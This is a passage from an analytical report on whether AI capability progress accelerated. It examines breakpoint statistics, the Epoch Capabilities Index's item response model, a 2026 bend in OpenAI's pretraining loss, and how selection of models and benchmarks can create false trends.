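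Andrews' values are for long series without a trend, so they are poorly suited to data from a dozen AI models. With so few data points, simulation is simpler and more reliable. The analyst fits a straight line, measures how widely the real scores scatter around it, and generates thousands of artificial histories that follow the line with random scatter of the same size. The analyst then runs the full procedure on each history, including the search for the best breakpoint. If 20% of these histories show a bend at least as strong as the one in the real data, the real bend is weak evidence that the trend changed.

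The artificial histories also have to imitate the selection. If the analyst kept only record-breaking models, the simulation must generate all the models and then apply the same filter, because that filter favours models that were lucky in their measurements. The simulated scatter should also reflect how models are related. Successive models often share a base model or a training method, so an unusually good one tends to have unusually good successors. Correlated errors like these make the trend wander and produce more false bends than independent errors do.

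### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which progress does speed up, to see how quickly their method would detect it. In their standard example, 600 models and 30 benchmarks come out over ten years. Capability rises at a constant rate until a set date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. They test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%. The method estimates each model's capability using only the remaining scores, fits a bent line to the frontier models, and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a set limit.

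When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did (a quarter of them according to the main text, a tenth according to the appendix). The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

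Detecting an acceleration within two to three months is optimistic for real data. The estimate is based on sixty models a year, so 10 to 15 new ones would appear in that time, all scattered around a single trend. Most real models are well below the frontier, and only nine set a new record on the ECI between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026. The assumed noise is also small, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units in the worked example, or about one month of progress at the frontier's measured pace of 0.55 units a year. That would be a scatter of 0.9 points on the scale of the six-model example. The published formula adds noise only before the acceleration, though that may be a notation error.

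They also assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution. One statistical test on the real data was consistent with a normal distribution, but three others rejected it. If outliers are more common in reality than in the simulation, surprising scores like the sixth one above will also be more common.

The false alarms are more worrying than the delay. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on artificial histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the chance of a real acceleration in some period is one in five, and the method never misses one, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag periods for further investigation. On the real data up to late 2025, it found a ratio of 1.95 for the best-known acceleration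 in AI capabilities, just short of the 2 they required to count it as an acceleration.

### A sevenfold bend in pretraining loss

A much larger bend appeared in November 2026 in pretraining loss, which can be measured without benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token. By late 2026, OpenAI's loss had fallen to about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

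Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts this ratio between about four and about ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

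The loss fell more than once, so a single lucky model cannot explain the fall. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which was at 0.876. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to 0.82, and OpenAI later got below 0.8. This looks more like a lasting change than a single step, although the steeper line covers at most nine months.

The size of the ratio is much less certain, because the early slope is small. Changing that slope by 0.01 a year barely changes the early line on a chart, but a slope of 0.032 would give a ratio of 4.9, and a slope of 0.012 would give 13.

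The early slope in turn depends heavily on the start date, because the loss fell unevenly before 2026. It dropped from 0.99 to about 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was at nearly the same level. If the record began with GPT-4, the early slope would therefore be close to zero. For example, the loss fell by about 0.006 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and progress in 2026 was around 30 times as fast as that. This ratio is very uncertain, however, because OpenAI gives GPT-4's loss only as "~0.91", and rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 17 and 180.

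But the first drop was quick. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's data, the loss fell by 0.08 a year until GPT-4, about half the pace of 2026. If GPT-3.5 dates from the launch of ChatGPT that November, the loss fell by 0.27 a year, faster than in 2026. "Seven times faster" compares 2026 with an average of this quick drop and the long plateau after it. A more informative summary is that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly until early 2023, stalled for nearly three years, and then began to fall quickly again.

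The result also depends on which models are included. Keeping only frontier models would remove most of the plateau, because the models on it set no records. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each had a lower loss than the one before. A line through those four falls by 0.034 to 0.038 a year, depending on the date given to GPT-3.5. With METR's later slope unchanged, the ratio would be between 4 and 5. Cotra and Denain also left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. It has no release date, so including it would mean choosing a date for it.

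Other companies' trends may not bend at the same time or by the same amount. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds this change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different test texts, so their curves cannot be compared point by point. Companies' ECI trends may also have bent at different times. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that the industry's 2024 bend was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar-sized one in late 2025.

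### What the loss was measured on

OpenAI says it chose its own code as the test text because it relies on these numbers most. Code is a narrow sample of what models have to predict, and a developer that adds more code to its training data could lower this loss without improving the model in other ways. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on such different text that their loss on code would be a poor measure of their general ability. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

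A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the plateau. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If each new token holds more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. For example, if each new token holds 5% more code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 on the old scale, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. Part of the stall would then be an artefact, and the ratio would shrink. However, a switch in 2024 would not explain the fall in 2026.

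Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested reporting bits per byte, which is the loss divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token. That would remove the tokenizer problem but not the dependence on the text. To check whether the bend depends on the text, developers would have to measure the same models on several kinds of text. Microsoft has shown that sharing is possible by testing its own MAI-2 Base, with OpenAI's permission, on the same code with the same tokenizer. It reported a loss of 0.819.

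Even a perfect model could not predict all of the code, so the loss has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor were 0.5, the early trend would have removed roughly 5% of the avoidable loss each year and the later trend roughly 50%, a ratio of about nine. OpenAI expects equal reductions in loss to mean more as models approach the floor. If that is right, the raw figures understate the acceleration.

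### Two measures that bend at different times

If lower loss means a more capable model, the benchmark indices should have bent in early 2026 too. Techkoll reports that METR found no such bend in the ECI or the METR Capability Index. Earlier, in 2024, the ECI sped up in the middle of OpenAI's plateau in loss.

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the earlier mismatch, since it can raise ability with almost no change in loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Three METR researchers hypothesize a broader cause. They suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason step by step, and that this skill raises benchmark scores but does not show up in pretraining loss. OpenAI's models have improved through both lower pretraining loss and better use of long outputs, in proportions that changed over time. An index that combines the two could therefore rise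 in a straight line even if one stalled while the other sped up.

The bend in loss is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the previous three years, but poor evidence that its models' abilities grew seven times as fast. It also does not show that AI was speeding up its own development. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

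The choice of slope still matters for the shared limits that OpenAI has proposed. The company expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace since February 2026, but nearly three years at the average pace of the years before.

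## Combining many benchmarks into one score

A developer can measure a model's pretraining loss directly, but Epoch AI estimates ECI scores from more than a thousand benchmark results. The estimation method affects how far apart two models appear and whether the trend in scores seems to bend.

### From scores to capabilities

The statistical model behind the ECI is an item response model, a type that researchers in education developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models, and the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

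score = σ(slope_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it takes about 35.

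Ho and colleagues originally fitted the formula by least squares, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between actual and expected scores plus a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each parameter. The penalty keeps the estimates finite. Without it, a model with perfect scores on every benchmark it took would get an infinite capability, because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. The fit had 253 free parameters, or about five scores per parameter.

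The public index now uses a Bayesian version of the same formula, introduced in a report of 4 November 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. This version gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one, and it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The published ECI is the average of that range. The new version has no ridge penalty, but it assumes in advance that slopes cluster around a common value, which still pulls poorly measured slopes towards that value.

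Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models. If every capability and difficulty rose by 10, or if they all doubled while the slopes halved, the formula would predict the same scores, so anyone building a scale has to fix two values. Ho and colleagues gave the old benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the ECI. These two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale (1.81 and 2.65), so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4, at 1.60, converts to 125, within a point of the 126 in the September data.

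Stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the ratio of two slopes, because it multiplies both by the same factor. But the two anchor models have no error bars because their scores are fixed, so any error in their benchmark results affects the scores of all the other models.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 AI models released in 2023 or later. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, mostly older tests. Before fitting, it rescales the scores so that guessing earns 0 and corrects for known mistakes in the tests. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers becomes 70%. If a model has several results on a benchmark at different settings, only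 the best one counts. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score.

### Three models and two tests

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and scored 50%. Model C has taken only a hard test and also scored 50%. Model B has taken both, with 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. Turned round, the formula reads

slope × (capability − difficulty) = ln(score/(1 − score))

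The right-hand side is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. If both slopes are 1 and A's capability is 0, then the easy test has a difficulty of 0, B has a capability of 2.2, the hard test has a difficulty of 4.4, and C has a capability of 4.4. C is therefore 4.4 units above A although they have no test in common, and progress from A to B to C looks steady, at 2.2 units for each step.

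C's position depends heavily on B's score on the hard test. If B had scored 5% instead of 10%, C would be at 5.1 with its own score unchanged. C's position also depends on the slope of the hard test, which these four scores cannot determine.

| Slope of the hard test | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C | C's score if A = 130 and B = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 190 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 170 |
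| 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 160 |

If the three models came out a year apart, the same scores could mean that progress sped up, held steady or slowed down. A fourth model that took both tests would help distinguish these cases. If it scored 97% on the easy test, its expected score on the hard one would be 17%, 29% or 59%, depending on the slope. But 97% lies on the flat part of the easy test's curve, where a small error in the score changes the prediction a lot. If the model's true level on the easy test were 95%, a slope of 1 would predict 19% on the hard test, close to the 17% that a slope of 0.5 predicts at 97%.

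### Weights that nobody set

Epoch AI derives benchmark weights from the fit instead of assigning them by hand, and explains that the benchmarks carrying the most signal get more weight. But the weights also depend on which benchmarks are included, in ways that have little to do with signal.

Each benchmark enters the fit as one average score, so MMLU's 16,000 or so questions count as a single result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though no model's answers had changed. Several benchmarks on the current list are closely related, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and at least five test programming, but the formula treats each one as separate evidence. METR's time horizon is also on the list, so any agreement between it and the ECI is partly due to that overlap.

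The mix of benchmarks can decide which model leads. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Counting only mathematics benchmarks, Astra scored 170, but counting only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A list with more programming and less mathematics could well have reversed the overall ranking.

A steeper slope also gives a benchmark more hidden weight. When a model's ECI is near a benchmark's difficulty, one ECI point changes its expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. If the two tests are equally noisy, each one's influence on the model's estimated ECI is proportional to the square of that change, so ARC-AGI counts nearly seven times as much as WeirdML for a model at about 145.

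The advantage doesn't last, because a large slope makes a benchmark sensitive only within a narrow range of capability, as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out. A model at 160 should already score about 96% on ARC-AGI, and WeirdML would then count 2.6 times as much as ARC-AGI in a least-squares fit. The Bayesian version assumes that scores near 0% and 100% scatter less, so ARC-AGI would still count for more at 160. The assumption about noise therefore affects whether abstract puzzles or machine-learning problems count for more in a frontier model's score.

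Missing scores also concentrate influence on a few tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rebuilt the index in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), adding more benchmarks and including groups of humans among the test-takers. Only 6% of the cells in its table contained a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Eight older question-answering tests had no results for any model released after mid-2024, so the distance between old and new models depends on the few tests that link them, as C's position depended on B.

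An error in such a link shifts all the newer models' scores together, which looks like a jump on a chart. With ten independent links, the error would be about a third as large as with one. But the errors do not cancel if the linking models are all biased in the same way, for instance because they come from one developer that trained heavily for one of the tests.

A single score also combines skills that do not always improve together. The Policy Lab's version has separate axes for abstract puzzles, science, agentic work and older question-answering, and it predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. Some of that improvement probably comes from the human test-takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. However, repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the lab added assumptions about the order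 of the human groups and about improvement from one release to the next.

### What the robustness checks covered

Ho and colleagues checked their fit by changing one input at a time. They dropped a random share of the benchmarks and refitted the index, 100 times. The median pace of progress barely changed, at 0.54 units a year against 0.55 with the full list, and the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64. But that range is about as wide as their main interval for the trend, 0.45 to 0.67, which covers a different source of error. If the two errors are independent, the combined interval is roughly 0.40 to 0.70.

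Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale made very little difference. A large difference was very unlikely, because without the ridge penalty a new anchor would only relabel the axis.

The third check replaced the logistic curve with a clipped line, on which the score rises linearly with capability between hard limits at 0% and 100%. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variance in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, a difference too small to strongly favor either.

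The results of these three checks don't include the effect on the slope ratio or the date of the bend, and a claim of acceleration depends on both. The average pace can stay the same even if the bend grows or disappears. Dropping benchmarks at random also leaves the mix of subjects roughly unchanged, so it doesn't test how a list with less mathematics and programming would affect the result. In each version of the formula, the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness.

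### Whether every point is the same size

Lewis argues that the ECI gets its intervals from the shared shape, and that there is little reason to believe the shape is shared. If four models released a year apart score 1, 2, 4 and 8, progress appears to accelerate. In base-2 logarithms the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and progress appears steady. Both scales put the models in the same order, so we cannot tell from the order alone which spacing is right.

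The ECI formula can be rescaled in the same way. If we replace the capability C with K = e^C, the expected score becomes K^slope/(K^slope + a constant for each benchmark), and every prediction stays the same. But a straight line in C is exponential growth in K. Scales like K are already in use. If all the slopes are 1, K works like the "strength" in the Bradley–Terry model behind chess ratings, where twice the strength means twice the odds of winning. One commenter on Lewis's essay replied that steady progress on the ECI and exponential progress in time horizons are therefore the same finding in different units. Lewis agrees that the two charts show essentially the same picture, and concludes that neither shape is a fact about capability.

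Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

People's impressions do not clearly support treating equal score differences as equal improvements. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, although many people found the first step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that there is too little data on the older models. Lewis gives the simpler explanation that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect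 them to match impressions.

Any bend can be removed by relabelling the scale so that each point above it counts for less, but every benchmark that spans the bend would then need a kink in its curve at the same capability. If smooth logistic curves clearly fitted better on the ECI scale than on the relabelled one, that would be a reason to prefer the ECI scale. The clipped-line check suggests that the data are not nearly good enough for this comparison, since they cannot distinguish a smooth curve from one with two sharp corners. Even with better data, it would remain doubtful that chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks must all follow the same shape of curve.

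Lewis also suggests how a false bend could arise. Designers write benchmarks to separate current models from the next ones, so the tests change along with the models. By Lewis's count, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the ridge penalty. If a new test's slope is underestimated by half, the apparent gains on it double, as in the example with three models. The ridge penalty makes such underestimates more likely because it shrinks slopes, though it shrinks capabilities too. Many of the new tests also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, so the index may have shifted towards those models' strengths just as they appeared. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the new tests may really be steeper and the formula may have allowed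 for that correctly.

Another commenter asked for tests of the objection. Epoch AI could refit the index with other curves and check whether the rise from 6 to 14 points a year remains. It could score each model using only benchmarks older than the model, which rules out tests designed with that model in mind. Or it could let a benchmark's slope differ for models released before and after it. Lewis expected the speed-up to remain under other curves and to shrink only mildly with older benchmarks, but would not treat either result as proof that the speed-up is real. If the speed-up vanished under another curve, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

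The test with older benchmarks gives very noisy estimates for strong models, because they score near 100% on those benchmarks. The noise alone could hide a bend. Lewis suggested simulating how far the benchmarks' curves would have to deviate from the logistic shape to produce a large false acceleration. This is probably the most useful test. If only extreme deviations can produce one, the objection matters much less in practice, though it remains correct in principle.

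A further reply compared the problem with temperature. Gas thermometers and thermometers based on electrical conductivity give two scales that agree only at the points where someone has forced them to, much as the ECI has two anchor models. Scientists and engineers cope by checking whether a measure predicts the outcomes they need. The original index did fairly well by that standard. Its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. An index that predicts well is useful, but this does not settle how its scale should be spaced, since K would predict time horizons just as well with a different formula.

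### Claims that need only the order

If Lewis is right, a safety rule that applies to every model scoring above GPT-5 can still work, because respacing the scale does not change which models score above GPT-5 or when the first one did. It also does not change whether a model set a new record.

Time lags also stay the same when the scale changes, because they are measured in calendar time. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored as high in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Giving that level of capability a different number would not change when open or closed models reached it. Speeds over the same stretch of the scale can be compared for the same reason. If one company takes six months to go from 150 to 155 and another takes twelve, the second takes twice as long on any scale.

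Extrapolated forecasts depend on the spacing of scores, just as slope ratios do. If yearly scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, a straight line through their logarithms predicts 16 for the following year, while repeating the last gain predicts 12. Scores would cross a threshold of 14 within one year under the first forecast, but only in the second year under the other.

Plotting ranks instead of scores doesn't make a trend more reliable. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, so the chart would look much the same, but a company could then make progress look faster by splitting one large release into several small ones. Ranks also depend on which benchmarks are included. GPT-6 Astra stays above Claude Fable 5.1 under any order-preserving rescaling of the September scores, but it might not on a different set of benchmarks.

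## Which models and benchmarks get into the data

Developers decide which models to release and which scores to publish, test designers decide what to test, and analysts filter what remains, so the models and benchmarks in these datasets are not a random sample. Each decision can move a threshold, and several of these practices changed around 2024, when progress on the ECI appears to have sped up.

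### How models get in

A frontier-only filter favours models with lucky scores, so record scores are too high on average. A lucky record also excludes later models that are more capable but score below it. The trend then looks flat until a model beats the record and steep once one does, which resembles an acceleration.

GPT-4 could be an example. It led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Its score in the breakpoint analysis is 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and the version that OpenAI released three months later scored 4 points less. But luck in this one score doesn't explain the speed-up, because the slope ratio rises slightly, from 1.85 to 1.92, if the later version replaces GPT-4 in the data and the bend stays in April 2024.

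The filter also counts the first model in the data as a record, however weak it is. In a dataset that began in 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B would count as a frontier model, although it scored almost 10 points lower than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier. GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after LLaMA-65B, so the data would begin with a 17-point jump.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Suppose the best model developers can build improves by 10 points a year. If they release a model once a year, the best available model is half a year old on average, so it is 5 points behind what they can build. If they switch to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to 0.4 points. The best available score gains almost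 5 extra points during the switch, even though research has not sped up.

Frequent releases also make the top score more likely to be inflated by luck. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score among three equally good models will be 1.7 points too high on average, and the highest among ten will be 3.1 points too high.

The same thing happens when an index keeps each model's best configuration, as the ECI does. Most models before late 2024 had one standard setting, while many newer ones let the user choose how long the model reasons. More reasoning often improves the answers, so most of the gain is probably real, but the best of several noisy results is still too high on average. This upward bias mostly affects models released after September 2024, so it adds a small step to the trend there, whereas an equal bias for every model would not change the trend.

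The choice of setting can also determine which model leads. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its "max" setting but only tied for first at "xhigh", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### What developers choose to show

The best evidence on selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

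To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If that margin is a 95% interval and Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, the best would have scored about 22 points above their average by chance.

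Real versions of a model differ, which increases the spread in their scores. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the gain from choosing the higher-scoring version may be genuine, because voters may actually prefer it. But the Arena did not guarantee that the public could use the version on its leaderboard. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the Arena.

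Access to the Arena's questions also helps models score higher. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A model can therefore cross a threshold without becoming much more capable in general.

Developers' own comparisons also depend on which tasks are counted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. Fable's score over all 122 tasks would be 7.4 points higher with full marks on those nine than with none, a difference larger than Astra's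 lead.

Safety limits may create the opposite incentive, since a company that wants to avoid extra precautions would prefer a lower score. The data also exclude unreleased models entirely. Mowshowitz reports that adding some of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of its recent speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Tests just out of reach, and tests a program can mark

Designers usually want a benchmark that current models fail, but choosing tasks this way can make scores jump between models even when capability hasn't improved. Suppose designers run the best current model once on each of 200 tasks and keep the ones it fails. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, about 100 tasks remain, and its recorded score on them is zero. An equally good successor would solve about 50 of them. Designers can avoid this by running the old model again on the finished benchmark,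 where it would also solve about 50.

People usually stop using a benchmark once it is saturated. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that METR's original measure of time horizons reached 17 hours in April 2026, and that METR then said it could no longer measure accurately with those methods. In raw scores alone, progress seems to slow as a benchmark saturates and to pick up again when a harder one replaces it. An item response model is meant to correct for this, but it can only do so if enough models have been tested on both benchmarks.

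Most benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that this biases them towards clear-cut problems and away from messy real work. There is good evidence that this bias makes models look more capable at work than they are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

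It is less clear that the bias makes progress look faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. That is rapid improvement on real work, but success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

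### The speed-up since 2024

Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is the best-known speed-up in pooled data. In about 80% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, a line with a change in slope scored better than a straight line on BIC, the stricter of the two criteria Epoch AI used. The same method showed a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

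Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the bend. Three of those six, DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, date from December 2021 and January 2022. Few benchmarks cover these three, and the interval for Megatron-Turing runs from 94 to 127. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023 but says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

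The size of the speed-up does depend on these three models, however. The table shows slope ratios from refitting Epoch AI's published scores with and without them. One fit has two lines that meet in April 2024, and the other has separate lines for reasoning models and other models.

| Record-setting models | Ratio if the lines meet | Ratio with separate lines | Step up to the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
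| All 17, from December 2021 | 1.85 | 1.6 | 5 points |
| The 14 from GPT-3.5 onwards | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7 points |

GPT-3.5 scored almost 9 points more than Megatron-Turing, released less than seven weeks earlier. Including that jump makes early progress look fast and the later speed-up look modest, while starting the data just after it makes early progress look slow. All four fits show a speed-up, so the claim that progress became faster is much better supported than any particular ratio. The data also don't show which shape is right, because the two fits in each row have nearly the same squared error.

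### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study covering the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes. One index covered mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a mathematics competition. The other was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the time since the first model, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

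| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A step and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One straight line or two joined ones, chosen by BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
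| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite scores at a finite date |

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first used only record-setting models. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, which gives more weight to models that held the record for a long time, such as GPT-4, but makes progress appear as a series of steps. The fourth drew straight lines between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

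Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later scores, then repeated each comparison with one model left out, or with a tenth of the timeline left out when the data were daily. A curve counted as a serious alternative if it predicted best in at least 5% of these reruns. With 20 or fewer models, a curve can reach 5% if removing a single model makes it the best predictor, so the rule is cautious about declaring one curve the best.

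The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Of the eight curves, the reasoning split was the best across the three, and it was the only one that allowed a sudden step. There are signs of a real step in the scores of individual models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.3 on the ECI, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model released two months later without reasoning training, scored 137.2. The gap between their intervals is narrow, but they do not overlap.

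A frontier-only filter removes this evidence, because GPT-4.5 set no record. Every record-setter in the breakpoint analysis from September 2024 onwards was a reasoning model. In such data, the reasoning models are the same models as those released after the summer of 2024, so the split would fit equally well if something else had changed at that time. Epoch AI acknowledges that, around then, developers also gave models more computing power to answer each question and used more reinforcement learning. Keeping models like GPT-4.5 in the data gives a better test of whether reasoning matters, but it still cannot separate these causes.

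Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split, so the study could not determine the growth rate. A constant faster pace and a gently accelerating curve give nearly the same scores over the six months on which Epoch AI mainly judged them, but very different scores over several years. The split's ratio of between two and three also comes from ECI data that start with GPT-3.5. In the smaller dataset above, that starting point alone raised the ratio from 1.6 to 3.0, so the choice of first model probably explains much of the difference from the earlier figure of 1.85.

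### Why three agreeing measures are not three confirmations

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. If so, the other three measures may show how quickly models improved at what developers trained them to do. But WeirdML's record is short, so its result is weak evidence by itself.

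These measures are not fully independent, although people often use one to check another. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, considers whether a speed-up in the time horizon might be an artefact of METR's coding tasks, and offers the ECI as a "sanity check" because the ECI sped up too. The mathematics index and the ECI share several tests. The measures also mostly test the same companies' models on tasks that a program can mark.

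If the choice of tests has a 20% chance of creating a false bend in any one index, the chance that three independent indices all show a false bend is less than 1%. If all three share the same fault, the chance remains 20%, and the second and third indices add no evidence that the bend is real.

Lewis proposes that the steeper tests that may have bent the ECI also affect METR's suite, where newer models likewise move on to steeper tests at about the time of the apparent speed-up. WeirdML is a rough control because it is a single benchmark that did not switch to steeper tests midway, and it showed no bend, as this explanation predicts. Lewis also sees a smaller bend in the mathematics index than in the ECI, which would fit the explanation, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

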